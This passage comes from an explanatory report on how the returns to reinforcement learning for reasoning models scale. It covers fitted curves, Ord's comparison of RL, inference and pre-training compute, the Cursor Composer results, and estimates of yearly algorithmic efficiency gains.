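With the longer answers, the model needs more than four times as much compute to reach half of its total gain. If both runs start from the same pass rate, between 0% and 40%, the fitted curves cross somewhere between about 28,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. A developer with only 10,000 GPU-hours would therefore get a better model from the short answers, but one who compared the two settings at that budget would choose the wrong one for a longer run.

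This trade-off didn't arise with Scout, which outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though it had used more compute in pre-training.

Several popular refinements mainly affected speed, including how the training scales the advantages, how it averages over tokens, and whether it penalizes long answers or interrupts them. Letting the chips that generate rollouts continue while others update the model also saved time, because fewer chips sat idle. When the researchers undid such choices one at a time, the fitted ceilings all stayed within 0.02 of each other. They had adopted 0.02 as their margin of error after three identical runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015.

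The two kinds of change are not sharply distinct. In earlier, shorter tests, dropping problems that the model almost always solved seemed to raise the ceiling, as did leaving out groups of attempts that were all correct or all incorrect. Neither effect exceeded the margin of error in the full recipe.

### Model size, repeated problems and transfer

Each of these curves describes one model. To find out how the returns change with size, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO. They measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems and fitted a power law:

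log L = −k × log C + constant, where k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

N is the number of parameters, and k measures how quickly extra compute reduces failures. Larger models have a higher k, but it levels off towards Kmax. One fit for the base models gives Kmax as 0.135 and N0 as 13.1 billion parameters, which implies:

| Model size | k | Fall in failure rate from ten times the compute | Pass rate after training |
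|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 61% |

Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubles the effect of extra compute, but increasing the size to more than twice that adds little. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one early on because its smaller size allowed more training steps.

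The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but Kmax was only about 0.09 in the corresponding fit. A developer can therefore reuse the formula from another model family, but not its constants.

Unlike the sigmoid, this power law has no ceiling, so its predicted failure rate approaches zero as compute grows. The two curves can still agree over the middle of a run, where progress is steady. Tan and colleagues also fitted an S-shaped curve with a floor under the failure rate, and it matched their data well. Extrapolating the power law far beyond the data is therefore risky. It implies that the 72-billion-parameter model could halve its failure rate with about 430 times the compute, but a ceiling could make that impossible however much compute is used.

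Their tests suggest that developers with a small set of training problems can reuse them many times. They kept the total amount of training fixed and drew it from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no visible harm, but using each 100 times led to clear overfitting. R1-Zero probably saw each question about four times, well below the 25 uses that appeared safe.

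The gains carried over to other mathematics tests, from school exercises to AIME, but hardly at all to programming or graduate-level science. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse as training continued. In Absolute Zero, training on coding tasks had improved performance in mathematics, so transfer between mathematics and coding may depend on the direction or on the method. Either way, a curve fitted to mathematics problems predicts improvement only in mathematics.

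### How many attempts to buy per question

A developer can use the same rollout budget for many questions with a few attempts each, or for fewer questions with many attempts. Tan and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts per question with the 7-billion-parameter models. The models always learned more per question with more attempts, but each step took more compute. The best number of attempts rose with the compute budget.

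Khatri and colleagues found that the choice between 8 and 32 attempts per question hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because they held the total number of rollouts per step constant, so using more attempts per question meant using fewer questions and did not raise the cost of a step.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per question rises with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and on the number and difficulty of the problems. It recommends spreading a small budget over more questions and moving towards more attempts per question as the number of training steps grows. A setting copied from a long run could therefore waste money in a short one.

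Rollouts use only part of the compute budget. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds total compute roughly fixed and compares ways of dividing it among model size, search, learning and feedback. It counts the compute used to score answers, which is negligible for a simple answer check but not when another model judges them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. If such rules held for reasoning models, developers could avoid some of the trial runs that reported costs leave out.

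### Dividing a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning

All these fits take the pre-trained model as given. Testing whether a developer should have put more compute into pre-training instead is much harder, because it means repeating both stages many times. Shen and colleagues made this feasible by using chess instead of language. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of moves from human games. They then fine-tuned the models on synthetic "reasoning" made of possible continuations, and ran reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution.

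For the main comparison, the researchers used models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and started reinforcement learning after different amounts of pre-training. From the resulting 36 runs, they could see which division of each total budget produced the best pass rate on a single attempt.

With a small compute budget, it was best to spend nearly all of it on pre-training, because a weak starting model gained too little from reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model. A fitted law put the best share at about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and at 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. Splits near the best one gave almost the same predicted result, so the exact share matters less than the trend.

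These percentages are shares of total compute. As a share of pre-training compute, the measure used in the comparison of published models, 32% becomes about 47%. R1-Zero's share was only about 0.2% in FLOP, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek should have used hundreds of times more compute for reinforcement learning, because chess models this small can't set a target for a language model and a budget in FLOP ignores reinforcement learning's low chip utilization. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps with the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 H200-hours. Their settings imply utilization of about 1%, even if every rollout reached its maximum length. If utilization was higher in pre-training, the best share of FLOP for reinforcement learning would be lower on a budget in dollars than on a budget in FLOP.

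### Predicting the result from pre-training

Shen and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning before running it. Most of their runs ended well before the curve flattened, so they replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, which approximates its middle section:

R = f(L) + g × log10(C/Cref)

Here L is the pre-training loss, and f(L) is the predicted pass rate at a reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, Cref, set at 10^20 FLOP. The slope g is the gain in predicted pass rate from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

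Models with lower pre-training loss ended up with higher pass rates, and at large amounts of reinforcement learning compute, loss predicted the ranking of pass rates almost perfectly (an absolute rank correlation of 0.99). The gain in pass rate from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute depended mainly on the amount of pre-training text and less on model size. Ten times as much text raised that gain by a little under two percentage points. Pre-training therefore gave reinforcement learning a better starting point and also made it more effective.

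When the researchers predicted each run from all the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. When they left out every run of the largest model size and predicted those runs from the rest, the error rose to nearly 5 points. The second figure is a better guide to how far off a forecast for an even larger model might be.

To test whether the pattern extends beyond chess, they pre-trained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions of it, pre-trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Lower pre-training loss again predicted higher scores, and versions pre-trained on more text again improved faster. This supports the general relation, but they tested only one model size, so the results can't show how the best division of compute changes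 with scale.

The chess numbers themselves are unlikely to transfer to language models. The chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens and needed no knowledge of the world, and their loss fell much faster with extra data than that of language models does.

### Easy and hard puzzles

The best use of compute also depends on how many attempts the user can give the model. When Shen and colleagues allowed 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly improved the larger models, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute. Yue and colleagues had found something similar in language models. Shen and colleagues could see why in chess, because they could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after training.

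They did this for a 50-million-parameter model. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and reinforcement learning made it more likely. On hard puzzles, training more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, so it did more than sharpen existing preferences. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured. These two effects partly cancel, so the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts can stay flat while the score on a single attempt rises.

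The written reasoning also changed unevenly. During training, the models considered a wider range of moves, and better ones, but did not look further ahead. They still struggled with puzzles that took many moves to solve.

### What a short run cannot reveal

Early in a run, very different ceilings can produce almost the same curve. Suppose a second hypothetical model also starts at 20% with a B of 2, but has a ceiling of 80% and a Cmid of 2,449 GPU-hours:

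| Compute | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 GPU-hours | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 28.0% | 28.6% |
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 52.0% | 63.6% |
| 16,000 GPU-hours | 59.4% | 78.6% |

The models differ by less than a point after 1,000 GPU-hours, a gap that ordinary noise could hide, but by 19 points after 16,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 GPU-hours could fit either curve and would have no good reason to prefer one.

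Shen and colleagues had this problem with every model size except 20 million parameters. They fitted ceilings for ten versions of the 20-million-parameter model with different amounts of pre-training. These ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher where the pre-training loss was lower. Finding the ceilings of the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

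Even a well-determined ceiling applies only to one model, recipe and set of problems. Scout's 0.71 shows that a ceiling of 0.61 is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues also checked their forecasts on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the curve smoother but less informative about new tasks. With small batches, their model kept improving on those problems after its scores on outside tests had stalled.

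Using pass rates adds another difficulty. Loss reflects small changes in the probability of every token, whereas a pass rate reflects only finished answers and depends heavily on how hard the problems are. Adding harder problems to the test would lower the ceiling even if the model stayed the same. Tan and colleagues found that progress levelled off at different rates on different mathematics tests, and they warn against treating their fitted constants as universal.

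The sigmoid also can't predict a collapse, because it never falls. When Khatri and colleagues trained their own model with a GRPO recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, it became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, though DeepSeek's original run lasted far longer. Instability usually followed a rise in the share of answers cut off at the length limit. At their standard batch size, a share of 10–15% typically destabilized training, while ScaleRL kept it below 5% for most of the run. A forecast from an early fit is therefore of little use unless the developer also monitors this share.

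## Comparing returns to reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference

A fitted curve predicts what more reinforcement learning will add to one model. The developer could instead spend the money on a better base model, or on inference compute, which lets the finished model write longer answers. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compared the three in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) and concluded that reinforcement learning gives by far the worst return. He had no access to frontier training runs, so he relied mostly on charts that OpenAI had published.

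### The slopes of OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, plots the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems against the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and the compute used to answer in another. In both charts, the points lie close to a straight line. Because the compute axes are logarithmic, this means that equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute, as Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*.

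OpenAI showed a third chart when it launched o3 in April 2025. It covers three tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute for o1 and one more for o3. Ord read these approximate values off the charts:

| Chart | What increased | Multiple | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Inference compute | 100 | 20% → 80% |
| o1 | Reinforcement learning compute | 100 | 33% → 66% |
| o3 | Reinforcement learning compute | 10,000 | 26% → 88% |

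He concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, but only 100 times as much inference compute. The 10,000 is a round number, and estimates from the o1 and o3 charts are reasonably close to it. A straight line through the o1 training scores gives about 4,300. That line is probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, though, and a logistic curve, which is a simple S-shape, through the same two scores gives about 11,000. The o3 chart gives 7,400 with a straight line and 4,500 with a logistic curve.

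Since 10,000 is the square of 100, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by x has the same effect as multiplying inference compute by √x. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore has the same effect as about a threefold increase in inference compute.

Ord checked this rule against the released models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a programming test. The second comparison is much weaker evidence because Ord did not know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had received. He could only say that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

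Both comparisons would also be misleading if the newer model had a better base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all use GPT-4o as their base, which would remove this problem. The claim is unconfirmed, and Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1.

### From inference to a GPT generation

Ord's most striking number is his estimate that the gain from one GPT generation's 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Two older studies, one by Jones on board games (2021) and one by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. Squaring this number, as the charts suggest, gives the reinforcement learning requirement:

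100 × pre-training ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

The last step squares the middle number, which greatly magnifies small errors in the inputs. If 100 times as much inference were enough to match a GPT generation, the estimate would be 10,000. If a better algorithm doubled the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, it would be 1,000. Both older studies also predate o1. Ord called the estimate an educated guess, and it is best read as a claim that the returns are poor, with great uncertainty about how poor.

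### What the unlabelled axes allow

OpenAI published the o1 charts without numbers on the compute axes, but comparing slopes requires only relative amounts of compute. Ord also found a later version from OpenAI with relative amounts marked, which confirms that each axis covers about a factor of 100.

The charts still can't show which kind of compute is cheaper. The two axes probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute, according to a reader's comment on *o1 a technical primer*. A company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but not on every answer.

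It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as training compute. Epoch AI thinks the o3 chart most likely shows reasoning training only. The chart's earliest version of o1 has a ten-thousandth of the final o3's compute, yet it solves about 25% of the AIME problems. GPT-4o, with its pre-training complete, averaged 9% on AIME 2024 in OpenAI's results table. If the axis showed total compute, a barely trained model would have easily beaten GPT-4o. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with highly incomplete pre-training, which makes little sense.

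OpenAI (2025) said o3 used an additional order of magnitude of both training compute and inference-time reasoning. This supports the tenfold increase on the chart but makes the training curve harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen a model's answers, as it did with R1-Zero. If the answers grew longer along OpenAI's training curve, some of the gain came from extra inference, and the return to reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length was even lower than Ord estimated.

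A stronger reason to doubt that the slope will persist is that newer algorithms may improve it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites a published comparison in which a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Better methods and more varied problems have probably improved the returns since then, but no public chart shows by how much at the frontier.

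### When cheap scaling ends

Ord's prediction that cheap scaling would soon end rests on the same arithmetic as Epoch AI's forecast about post-training after GPT-5. With s now the cost of reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training cost, multiplying reinforcement learning by m changes total training cost by a factor of:

(1 + m × s) / (1 + s)

For a hypothetical model that costs $100 million to pre-train, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has these effects:

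| Reinforcement learning before | Reinforcement learning after | Total training cost | Increase in total | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (1%) | $10 million | $101 million → $110 million | 1.09× | $9 million |
| $10 million (10%) | $100 million | $110 million → $200 million | 1.8× | $90 million |
| $100 million (parity) | $1 billion | $200 million → $1.1 billion | 5.5× | $900 million |
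| $1 billion (10 times pre-training) | $10 billion | $1.1 billion → $10.1 billion | 9.2× | $9 billion |

If each tenfold increase raises scores by the same amount, each row adds the same improvement as the row above but costs ten times as much. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning had already grown by about a factor of a million by November 2025, while at most doubling total training cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about 500,000. He illustrated such an increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. The company would need five new data centres of the same size for each of those chips.

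More reinforcement learning can still be worth paying for after parity, because the developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Under Ord's rule, the alternative to a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is to triple the length of the answers, which adds twice the original serving bill. In the parity row, the extra $900 million of reinforcement learning is cheaper than longer answers if serving the model at the original answer length would cost more than $450 million over its lifetime. In the first row, that threshold is only $4.5 million.

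Parity here means equal dollars or GPU-hours, which a developer reaches well before parity in FLOP because of reinforcement learning's low utilization.

In 2025, Epoch AI had already used growth rates alone to predict a slowdown. It noted that if reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

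### Information gained per FLOP

Ord offered a possible explanation for the poor returns in a separate essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compared how many bits of information each kind of training gives a model to learn from. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss.

In pre-training, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. With roughly 100,000 possible tokens, each one can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Tokens provide less as the model gets better at predicting them, and Ord estimated that each provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

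In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a complete answer before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result provides on average:

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

Learning whether an answer succeeded provides at most 1 bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and to 0.08 at 1%. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task of a million tokens at most 0.000001. These are 30,000 and 3 million times less than the 3 bits per token from pre-training. Ord gives the overall range as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less.

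The same calculation for R1-Zero shows that this ratio is a poor measure of the value of training. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct. At 3 bits per token, V3's pre-training text provided 44 trillion bits, about 16,000 times as many per FLOP. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold, so a bit about whether a solution worked can evidently be far more useful than a bit about the next word on a web page.

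Ord acknowledges that information differs in value and that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A developer could also provide more than one bit per attempt by giving partial credit. He thinks scarce information may mainly limit breadth, with reinforcement learning producing deep skill in the trained subjects but few unplanned abilities elsewhere.

Even a very large inefficiency doesn't by itself explain a shallow slope. Suppose that reinforcement learning always needs k times as much compute as some other method to achieve the same result. If the other method's score is a + b × log10(C), the score from reinforcement learning is:

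a + b × log10(C/k) = (a − b × log10(k)) + b × log10(C)

The constant k moves the line down, or equivalently to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The slope becomes shallower only if the inefficiency gets worse as training continues.

Longer answers could have this effect. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts completed, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then produces only ten times as many rollouts. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of rollouts, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length.

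That would explain part of Ord's result. His millionfold estimate implies a slope a third as steep as pre-training's, because reinforcement learning needs six tenfold increases where pre-training needs two. Repeated use of a narrow set of problems could also explain some of the difference. Developers can counter both causes by limiting answer length or collecting more varied problems, so the slope need not be permanent.

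### Whether longer answers can replace training

Ord's exchange rate assumes that a developer could reach the same score with more compute for either reinforcement learning or inference. This assumption fails when extra inference no longer raises a model's score. For example, if a model levels off at 60% on some test and further reinforcement learning would raise that level to 80%, a developer who needs 70% cannot replace the training with more inference.

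In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that reinforcement learning had enabled models to do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many in the test suite of METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. But it agreed with Ord that the new ability often comes from using longer outputs productively, so users still have to pay for them.

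The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide the credit for a gain that needs both. Ord and Epoch AI each tried to divide it by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that they assumed was its base. On hard competition mathematics, Ord attributed 6 points to better answers of the same length and another 28 to answers up to about 30 times longer. Epoch AI estimated a roughly even split between training and extended thinking. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, and Epoch AI's method counted the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training. Ord's method separates the effect of training from the effect of longer answers more cleanly, although both methods depend on the same guess about the base model.

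Higher running costs are also less worrying when the model does larger tasks. Suppose a model spends $2 on work that would cost $100 in human labour, and a later model spends $20 on work that would cost $1,000. The bill has grown tenfold but is still 2% of the human cost. For a buyer, the later model is effectively more expensive only if its cost rises faster than the value of the work. This argument is more convincing for software projects than for subscribers who keep asking the same kinds of question and won't pay ten times as much for somewhat better answers.

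Epoch AI also expects the burden to be temporary, because it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

### What the first reasoning models gained

Reasoning training can produce a very large initial gain even if scaling it further brings poor returns. Epoch AI estimated that, without reasoning training, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI reported single-attempt scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o and 77.3% for o1 on that test.

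To get this estimate, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to GPQA scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then used the curve to find the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result is called a compute-equivalent gain. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same method gave gains between 1 and 100 on various tests, with a central estimate of about 10.

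On a logarithmic scale, a factor of nine is nearly half of a GPT generation's 100-fold increase. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models it examined had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, so the first round of reasoning training produced a large gain for little extra compute. But the factor of nine includes the benefit of longer answers, which users pay for each time. It also measures the whole gain from introducing reasoning, whereas Ord's slopes measure the gain from scaling it further.

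The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Epoch AI fitted the curve to only a few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions, and the pairing of o1 with GPT-4o is an assumption. It also attributed all improvement in the ordinary models to compute, though better pre-training methods must have contributed. Epoch AI warned that this could make the gain from reasoning look smaller than it was.

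Its wider comparison offers some evidence against Ord's worry about breadth. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks examined. They improved little or not at all, for example, on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, and on a creative writing test. However, most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, so the sample favours tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

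### The prediction and the evidence from 2026

Ord's original October 2025 version allowed for one more tenfold increase before cheap scaling ended, and his November revision allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. In a 2026 forum discussion, *The Scaling Sequence Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he expected about one tenfold increase before reinforcement learning matched pre-training and another beyond that, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford training runs of that size. He predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027.

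Continued improvement in 2026 therefore doesn't refute him. He also pointed out that tests that ignore cost might not show a slowdown, since developers can keep raising scores by spending more on inference.

The most direct new evidence comes from Cursor, which makes AI coding software. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model had. Performance kept improving on Cursor's internal benchmark of real coding problems, with the largest gains on hard tasks. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that more reinforcement learning can still improve a model after post-training compute exceeds pre-training compute.

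It is also consistent with Ord's arithmetic. If all the post-training was reinforcement learning and it only just exceeded pre-training, reinforcement learning compute rose from about 5% to 100% of pre-training compute. That 20-fold increase would have raised total training compute by a factor of only 1.9. Another 20-fold increase would raise it by a factor of 10.5.

Later Cursor models seem to have gone well past parity. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on an open base model, nearly six times the remaining 15%, which presumably went into the base model itself. Cursor doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the other training, so we can't tell from this figure how far reinforcement learning alone has scaled. A company that starts from a free base model also never has the cheap phase that Ord described, because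 a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises its costs almost tenfold from the start. That Cursor pays for it anyway shows that expensive scaling can still be worthwhile for a narrow commercial product.

The Composer models also show that results can improve without more reinforcement learning. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued pre-training an open model, Kimi K2.5, on text with an emphasis on code. Lower pre-training loss improved performance after reinforcement learning, which agrees with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. Some of the gain measured after reinforcement learning therefore comes from pre-training.

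The same problem applies to progress at the largest companies. SemiAnalysis claims that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months, but that the company has since fixed its problems with pre-training. In the same forum discussion, Ord expected developers to return to pre-training and combine all three kinds of scaling. If they have done so, a higher benchmark score in 2026 could reflect a better base model, longer answers, better training problems or more reinforcement learning, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

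A proper test would use one base model and a fixed answer length, and would publish scores at known amounts of reinforcement learning compute, both below and above the amount used for pre-training. Cursor's comparison of Composer 1 and 1.5 comes closest because both use the same base model. But Composer 1.5 also generates thinking tokens before it acts and summarizes its work when it runs out of context, so some of its improvement may come from extra inference.

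## Comparing a reported cost with the long-run trend

Long before reasoning models existed, developers needed less compute each year to reach the same ability. A low reported cost is therefore surprising only if it falls below this trend. To check, a reader needs an earlier model of similar ability, the time between the two models, and the usual yearly fall in compute.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3

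If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model released t years later should need:

expected FLOP = earlier model's FLOP / r^t

If we know the compute of two equally able models, we can solve for the rate instead:

r = (earlier FLOP / later FLOP)^(1/t)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its training compute, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released V3 21 months later, after pre-training that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6.1 times less. These figures imply that compute fell by a factor of 6.1^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.8 a year. The factor would be 4.2 if GPT-4 took twice the estimated compute, and 1.9 if it took half.

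This rate is a lower bound if V3 was better than GPT-4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o scores 1.77. In the paper's central estimate, the score rises by 0.168 each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Reaching GPT-4o's score with GPT-4's methods would therefore have taken 2.75 times as much compute as GPT-4 used (e^(0.17/0.168)). If V3 was as good as GPT-4o, the yearly rate rises from 2.8 to 5.0.

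Another possible starting point is Llama 3 70B, which Meta released eight months before V3. According to Erdil's Epoch AI analysis, it took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Halving compute in eight months is equivalent to reducing it by a factor of 2.8 a year, which is again a lower bound. But Erdil made the same comparison with later versions of Llama 3 70B, the last of which came out in the same month as V3, so some of the difference comes from the developers rather than from progress over time.

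Differences between developers can outweigh the trend when models are released only months apart. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the base model, and speculatively estimates 4 × 10^25 for o1. R1 came out four months after o1's preview, so a tenfold reduction in compute would imply a 1,000-fold efficiency gain per year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year. The comparison works best when the models are at least a year apart and the earlier one was efficient for its time.

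A comparison with the long-run trend must also use the total compute behind the later model. The $294,000 figure for R1 covers only its reasoning training, so it can't be compared with the cost of GPT-4. The trend describes all the compute needed to reach an ability, including the compute used to train the base model.

### What the efficiency estimates measure

Published estimates of the yearly fall range from about 3 to 60, largely because they measure different things.

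*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest estimate. It takes Hoffmann's formula for pre-training loss and replaces the parameters N and the data D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year. Using the growth rates that best fit published models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, not reasoning training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

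Ho and colleagues later used their capability score C instead of loss:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the return to scaling it, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in scale. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families separately gave 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range was 1x to 50x. If k is lower, compute accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more.

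The main estimate leaves out distilled models because their final training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6x to 5x. The paper's other methods gave about 9x for the most compute-efficient models, 10x from directly comparing models of similar ability, and 20x from a simple regression.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) has the highest figures. It measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be faster than progress by the leaders because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to train on the leader's outputs.

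Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute for that level. The median reduction was 16x per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x. His best guess was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

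A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections are stronger. Newer developers may have trained with these benchmarks in mind, the compute figures mostly leave out post-training, and the index uses each reasoning model at its highest effort. Scher's own check illustrates the last problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of 40x a year, but it costs more to use because it writes many more tokens.

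In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate was about 4x a year. His figure is for cost and seems to include gains from better hardware and engineering, which reduce the bill without reducing the FLOP. He started from 1.68x a year, which his team published in 2020. That equals a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

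| Estimate | Fall per year | What falls |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | Pre-training compute for the same loss, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | 4x (a guess) | Cost of training a model of the same quality |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1–50x) | Training compute for the same capability score at the frontier, without distilled models |
| Scher | 16–60x | Training compute to match a benchmark score that somebody has already reached, 2023–2025 |

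*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The first two are the 3x and 4x in the table, and the third comes from the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Their agreement may be partly coincidence, because one measures loss, one is a guess about training cost and one measures the cost of using models.

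Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed most of this literature in early 2026 and estimated efficiency gains of about 10x a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Any single rate should be treated with caution because the gains can depend on scale. In one experiment, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like yearly progress may therefore come from using the same ideas with more compute. The review attributes much of the rest to better data. GPT-2 and V3 are almost six years apart, which implies a millionfold gain at 10x a year, and the differences in their design seem too small to explain that.

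### How the verdict changes with the rate

We can apply each rate to GPT-4's estimated compute to see what a model of equal ability should have needed in December 2024:

| Fall per year | Expected compute | V3's compute as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 |
| 6x | 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 |
| 10x | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 |
| 16x | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 |
| 60x | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 210 |

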